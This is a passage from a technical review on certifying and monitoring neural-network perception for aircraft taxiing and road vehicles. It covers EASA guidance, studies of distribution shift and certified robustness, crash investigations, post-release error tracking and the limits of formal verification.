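No aviation regulator has yet issued final rules on how much weight to give a proof or a monitor. The most detailed European guidance is a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024, whose use cases include an automated taxiing system from Boeing. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval, and the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects.

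Much of the evidence the paper calls for concerns the operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) read the guidelines as requiring proof that the domain has been covered completely, without critical gaps, and argue that this is difficult with existing methods when there are many parameters. For example, the landing cone for the runway detector of Dario and colleagues has six measurements, and dividing each into only ten bands gives a million combinations. Their 6,410 training images can cover at most 0.64% of these, even without counting weather or time of day.

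EASA also asks for bounds on how well a network generalises from its training data to new inputs. As Christensen and colleagues note, EASA acknowledges in its concept paper that the statistical bounds available for large networks are usually too loose. They argue that a safety net solves the problem because checking every point leaves no new inputs to generalise to. The argument works for the points in a table, but a camera network has no comparable list of inputs, so it would still need a statistical bound.

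A new version of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) published as a draft in June and opened for comment until 12 August, would split this requirement in two. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a human may supervise remotely or not at all. Christensen and colleagues read it as requiring one bound before applicants verify the trained model and another afterwards. Their exhaustive check satisfies the second requirement but not the first.

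EASA began moving towards binding requirements on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for public comment. The rulemaking plan, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on the 2024 concept paper and leaves changes for particular areas of aviation, such as airworthiness and air traffic management, to later subtasks. EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

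The same conference paper treats monitoring as a task for the organisation as well as for the aircraft. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A box monitor that raises an alarm on one frame does only part of this work. Someone also has to collect the alarms, notice if they become more frequent at one airport, and decide whether the network may stay in use there.

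Aerospace companies are also waiting for an industry standard, AS6983, known in Europe as ED-324. A joint SAE and EUROCAE working group is preparing it, and Christensen and colleagues still call it forthcoming. Researchers have already drafted a certification argument for the ACAS Xu safety net that matches its evidence to the standard's expected objectives. The argument uses the lookup table as the formal specification, so it cannot serve as a template for a perception network.

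Cars already have a published document, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes in a list of AI standards. Its scope, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, concentrates on machine learning inside the vehicle and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that there is no "unreasonable risk". Unlike aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, this phrase gives engineers no number from which to calculate an acceptable miss rate for a monitor.

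## Distribution shift in deployed systems

Proofs of local robustness cover few of the images a vehicle's cameras will capture after release, but a robust network might still be more reliable on the rest. Researchers can test this by measuring how well many networks withstand artificial changes to images and comparing the results with the networks' errors on new, unaltered photographs.

### Artificial and natural changes

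Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, under 213 conditions. In some conditions, software altered existing test images by adding noise, simulated fog or small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. In others, the networks classified different photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on the original test set and ImageNetV2, but all the networks did worse on ImageNetV2.

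Comparing accuracy on the new photographs alone would be misleading, because a network that does well on the old ones usually does well on the new ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. They call the difference from this prediction effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

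Here acc₁ and acc₂ are network f's accuracies on the old and new photographs. If networks with 80% accuracy on the old photographs typically get 70% on the new ones, a network that gets 80% on the old and 73% on the new has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For deliberately chosen pixel changes, the kind local robustness concerns, the correlation was −0.05. A network's resistance to such changes is therefore almost no help in predicting how it will handle the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

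Video was an exception. Networks trained to resist pixel attacks kept their accuracy across neighbouring frames better than the trend predicted, by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But this training also lowered their overall accuracy. On the first dataset, networks of a common design were 8.5 points less accurate with the training than without it, even when scored on the worst frame of each sequence.

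Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Another network gained nothing from training on 300 million images.

These results are evidence against treating pixel robustness as a general sign of reliability. They are not a direct test of proofs, because the researchers measured robustness by attacking the networks, not by verifying them.

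### Certified networks in bad weather

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested networks certified with randomized smoothing, which gives a distance around each image within which the label cannot change. Their score is the average certified distance over all test images, with mislabeled images counted as zero. They then corrupted the images in software and recomputed the certificates.

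| Images and training | Unaltered | All corruptions | Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | Noise, pixelation, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary noise training | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.521 |
| ImageNet, ordinary noise training | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 | 0.385 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.239 | 0.567 |

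On ImageNet, the group of corruptions that includes fog cut the average distance by about three-quarters. Sun and colleagues trace this to the training noise, which changes each pixel independently and so consists largely of fine detail, whereas fog changes whole regions together. Their method, FourierMix, alters both coarse and fine patterns in the training images and rewards the network for giving consistent answers. On ImageNet, most of the improvement seems to come from the consistency reward, since adding an existing version of it to ordinary noise training already raised the average under corruption to 0.395.

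Distribution shift does not make a certificate false. A smoothed network can even certify its prediction for a foggy image as the image arrives, although the predicted label may be wrong. The vehicle cannot compute Sun and colleagues' score itself, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

Certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, has shown more encouraging results. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that networks trained this way handled corrupted handwritten digits better than ordinary networks did, except when the corruption changed the brightness. It concludes only that the method has the potential to improve performance on unfamiliar data, and results on digits may not carry over to images of taxiways.

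The main results also show that the share of images proved robust is a poor way to compare networks, because two networks that are about equally hard to attack can have very different shares. One digit classifier, trained to resist attacks, withstood them on 93.83% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Another network, trained for verification, withstood attacks on 94.66% of the images, and the verifier proved it robust on 93.95%.

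### Newer evidence from driving scenes

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about artificial tests. They studied networks that assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road or person, all trained on a standard collection of street scenes called Cityscapes. They scored each network on software-altered versions of these scenes and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

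| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues take the overall figure as support for using artificial corruptions to compare networks. But unlike Taori and colleagues, they correlated raw scores without subtracting what each network's ordinary accuracy would predict. Ordinary accuracy alone can produce a high correlation. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the rank correlation between 13 classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images and their accuracy on corrupted ones was 0.99. The results of 2020 and 2025 are therefore compatible, because better networks tend to do better on all kinds of images, but robustness to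 artificial changes may add little information beyond that.

A correlation also describes how the networks rank, not how much accuracy they lose. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that even the ranking can depend on the strength of the change, and that averaging scores over all strengths hides this. The low figure for fog is the most troubling one for an airport. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so the software fog in the runway experiment may be a poor guide to how that detector and its monitors would behave in real fog.

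### Crashes in unexpected conditions

Road accident reports give some idea of how perception systems encounter conditions their designers did not allow for. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

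The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. The findings do not explain why the classifier kept changing the object's class, so it is unclear whether an anomaly detector would have flagged the images as unusual. A simpler monitor that checked whether an object kept the same class might have raised an alarm.

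Two recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, involved ordinary roadside objects. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and told the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that its software had given the pole a low damage score. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 vehicles because an earlier version of the software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had counted 16 such collisions, none causing injuries. NHTSA closed its own investigation of Waymo's cars in July 2025.

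A low damage score suggests that the car may have detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. If so, neither a better camera network nor an anomaly detector would have solved the problem. The account of the barrier collisions is too brief for outsiders to tell whether a car failed to detect a chain or detected it but failed to avoid it.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in reduced visibility from sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, which is what a runtime monitor is meant to do. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and the four reports alone do not show whether the network misread the scene, a monitor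 failed to detect the problem, or the driver reacted too late.

### Counting errors after release

A manufacturer can detect that a network is getting worse before it causes a crash. In *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed tests that raise an alarm only if the error rate rises by more than a tolerated amount. A change in the images should not trigger an alarm if the network still handles them well. Their bounds on the error rate remain valid however often engineers check them.

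A running total, like the one in conformal test martingales, shows how such a test can work. Suppose an error rate of up to 5% is acceptable. The total starts at 1, and the engineers multiply it by 2.9 after each error and by 0.9 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 5%, it does not grow on average:

0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

If the chance of an error on each image is at most 5%, whatever happened on earlier images, the total has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. If the error rate rises to 20%, the total typically reaches 1,000 after about 54 images. A rise to only 10% takes about 590 images to detect this way, though more cautious multipliers would be faster.

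However, the test needs a correct answer for every image, which the vehicle does not have. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend keeping records so that engineers can later find failures that the monitors missed. People could label a sample of these records, but at one labelled image a minute, the test in the example would take almost an hour to detect a fourfold rise in errors. It could reveal lasting changes, such as a shifted camera or repainted taxiways, but a patch of fog would pass before the test detected it.

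### Estimating accuracy without labels

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, try to do without new labels by using the alarms of an anomaly detector. Let h be the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags and a the share of familiar ones that it flags by mistake. If a fraction p of all images is unfamiliar, the total share of flagged images is

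t = hp + a(1 − p)

The operator can observe t and solve for p:

p = (t − a)/(h − a)

The network's accuracy is then the average of its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and 13.5% of recent images raised an alarm. Then p is 0.085/0.85, or 10%. If the network is right on 94% of familiar images and 25% of unfamiliar ones, its estimated accuracy is

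0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 87.1%

On five datasets, including medical images and camera-trap photographs of animals, the accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. This was often far better than assuming accuracy had not changed, though not when unfamiliar images were rare.

The method can also help decide when to stop using a network. In a medical example with illustrative costs, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that once about 40% of the images were unfamiliar, using a network without a detector cost more than having a clinician check every image. With a detector that called in the clinician, the network didn't become the more expensive option until about 90% of the images were unfamiliar.

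However, the calculation depends on h and the network's accuracy on unfamiliar images, which engineers must measure beforehand on labelled examples. If the detector flags only half of the images with a new kind of fog, the alarm share in the example falls to 9.5% and the estimated accuracy rises to about 90%, although the true accuracy is still 87.1%. The network's accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of unfamiliar image. The medical-image network was right on 71% and 74% of images from two unfamiliar sources but only 33% from a third.

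Rare changes are even harder to measure. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector in the example would flag about 508 images in 10,000, compared with 500 if all were familiar. Chance alone typically moves this count by about 22, so the operator could not tell the two cases apart.

Another approach estimates a network's accuracy from its own confidence. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, the best such estimate on corrupted images was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points. That may be good enough to choose between two networks, but for a network that should be wrong at most 5% of the time, the estimate's average error is about as large as the permitted error rate.

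Conformal methods, which set aside labelled images to calibrate a guarantee, have a similar problem when conditions change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a classifier calibrated on 1,000 clear photographs to return a set of labels likely to include the right one. On noisy photographs, the set included the right label 87% of the time at the weakest noise and only 50% at the strongest. Methods that allowed for a shift did better but also got worse as the noise increased.

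No method that relies only on the images can detect a pure concept shift, such as the one caused by moving the camera, because the images stay the same and so does any estimate based on them. If the network is right on 94% of its images before the move and only 30% afterwards, an estimate of 94% would be wrong by 64 points after the move. An estimate of 62%, halfway between, would be wrong by 32 points both before and after, and any other estimate would have a larger worst-case error.

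### Safety margins that grow with uncertainty

A vehicle can also react to unfamiliar images by keeping further away from obstacles. In *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025), this extra distance depends on an uncertainty score that the vehicle computes for each sensor reading. Before release, engineers take familiar readings with known correct answers and find the largest ratio of error to score. In operation, the vehicle multiplies this ratio by the current score to get a margin for error. If the largest ratio came from an error of 0.2 m at a score of 0.1, a reading with a score of 0.4 gets a margin of 0.8 m. A control barrier function, which keeps a vehicle out of unsafe states, then uses this margin to limit steering and speed.

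Yun and Azizan tested the method in simulation on a small racing car with a laser scanner. The car's perception network was trained on small round obstacles and tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. One version of the method computes its score from a single network, using a technique called SCOD, and the other compares the outputs of several networks, known as an ensemble. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each controller.

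| | No adaptive margin | SCOD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance within the predicted range | not measured | 20.6% | 70.3% |

Both versions prevented every collision, but the ensemble was so cautious that the car usually got stuck. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera in a washed-out scene meant to resemble dense fog. The robot collided in 97% of runs without the margin and in none with it.

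The last row of the table shows why these results are not a guarantee. With SCOD, the true distance lay outside the predicted range almost four times out of five, yet the car never collided. Its safety must have depended partly on the particular obstacles and controller, not just on correct error limits. With no collisions in 1,000 independent runs, the true collision rate on similar runs could still be up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For the robot, which made 100 runs with each controller, it could be up to 3%.

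Yun and Azizan call their evidence empirical and acknowledge that the method depends on the score rising when the input is unfamiliar. When no permitted action satisfies the safety condition, the controller may also violate it, with a heavy penalty in its calculation. The method is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not extend the proof to unfamiliar images.

### Retraining and verification

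If errors increase after release, engineers will usually want to retrain the network on the new images. A proof applies to particular weights, so it no longer covers the network once those weights change. For example, the output of the neuron max(0, 3a − b) never exceeds 0.1 when a is at most 0.3 and b is at least 0.8. If retraining raises the weight from 3 to 3.2, the output can reach 3.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.16, so the old limit no longer holds.

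A retrained network may be less robust than the one it replaces, even if it does just as well in tests. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks of the same design trained from different random seeds. For handwritten digits, the standard deviation across networks was 0.057% for accuracy and 28.9% for certified robustness. For images used to identify frost on Mars, the figures were 0.198% and 11.8%.

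An engineer could train several networks and keep the one proved robust on the most test inputs, but its advantage might not carry over to other images. In one study, researchers split their 100 test inputs into halves and compared the networks' proved robustness on each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 for digits but as low as 0.311 for Mars frost. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, with few networks, all of a single design.

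Engineers can sometimes reuse part of an old proof. If the requirement in the example were that the output stay below 0.2, the original proof would leave a margin of 0.1. Changing the weight from 3 to 3.2 raises the output by at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the requirement still holds. But for a large network, bounding the difference between the old and new outputs over the whole input set can itself be a hard verification problem. When conditions change, a manufacturer may therefore have to choose between delaying an improvement and releasing a network without a current proof.

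### Can a proof be about the physical world?

Some researchers think developers should respond to these difficulties by basing proofs on better models of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of AI systems in general build three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check. The guarantee is relative to the world model. Because that model can include uncertainty, the proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

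Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that this can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. His argument can be put in three steps:

1. A proof is about a mathematical model, and any model of a complicated physical situation is approximate.
2. Making the model accurate enough would often take more detailed measurements than anyone can obtain.
3. Physical systems wear out and people alter them, so even an accurate model can become wrong after the proof is finished.

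Dalrymple and colleagues state openly that verification depends on a world model. Engineers have long designed bridges and aircraft with approximate models, and a bridge model does not have to describe every detail of the steel if the safety margin is larger than the model's error. The use of an approximate model is therefore a decisive objection only if its error is too large or unknown.

The second step matters more, but how much depends on what is being modelled. Two short equations describe the motion of a taxiing aircraft well enough to be useful, and engineers can measure tyre grip and wind and allow for a range of values. There is no comparable limit on how much a camera image taken in fog can differ from a model's prediction. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* makes the related criticism that robustness research often studies small, bounded pixel changes, while the practical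 threats are rain, fog and deliberate alterations to a scene.

A world model does not always need to predict every pixel. The sequence monitor for TaxiNet, for example, needs only a model of the aircraft's motion, which is much easier to build than a model of its camera images. A monitor for a car in traffic would also have to predict what other drivers do, and no equations describe drivers as reliably as they describe an aircraft's motion.

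In the third step, Dickson objects to treating a proof as permanent. Aviation's scheduled inspections already offer a partial answer, since they could include checking that the camera is where the proof assumes it to be. But an inspection cannot confirm that the next bank of fog will look like those in the model.
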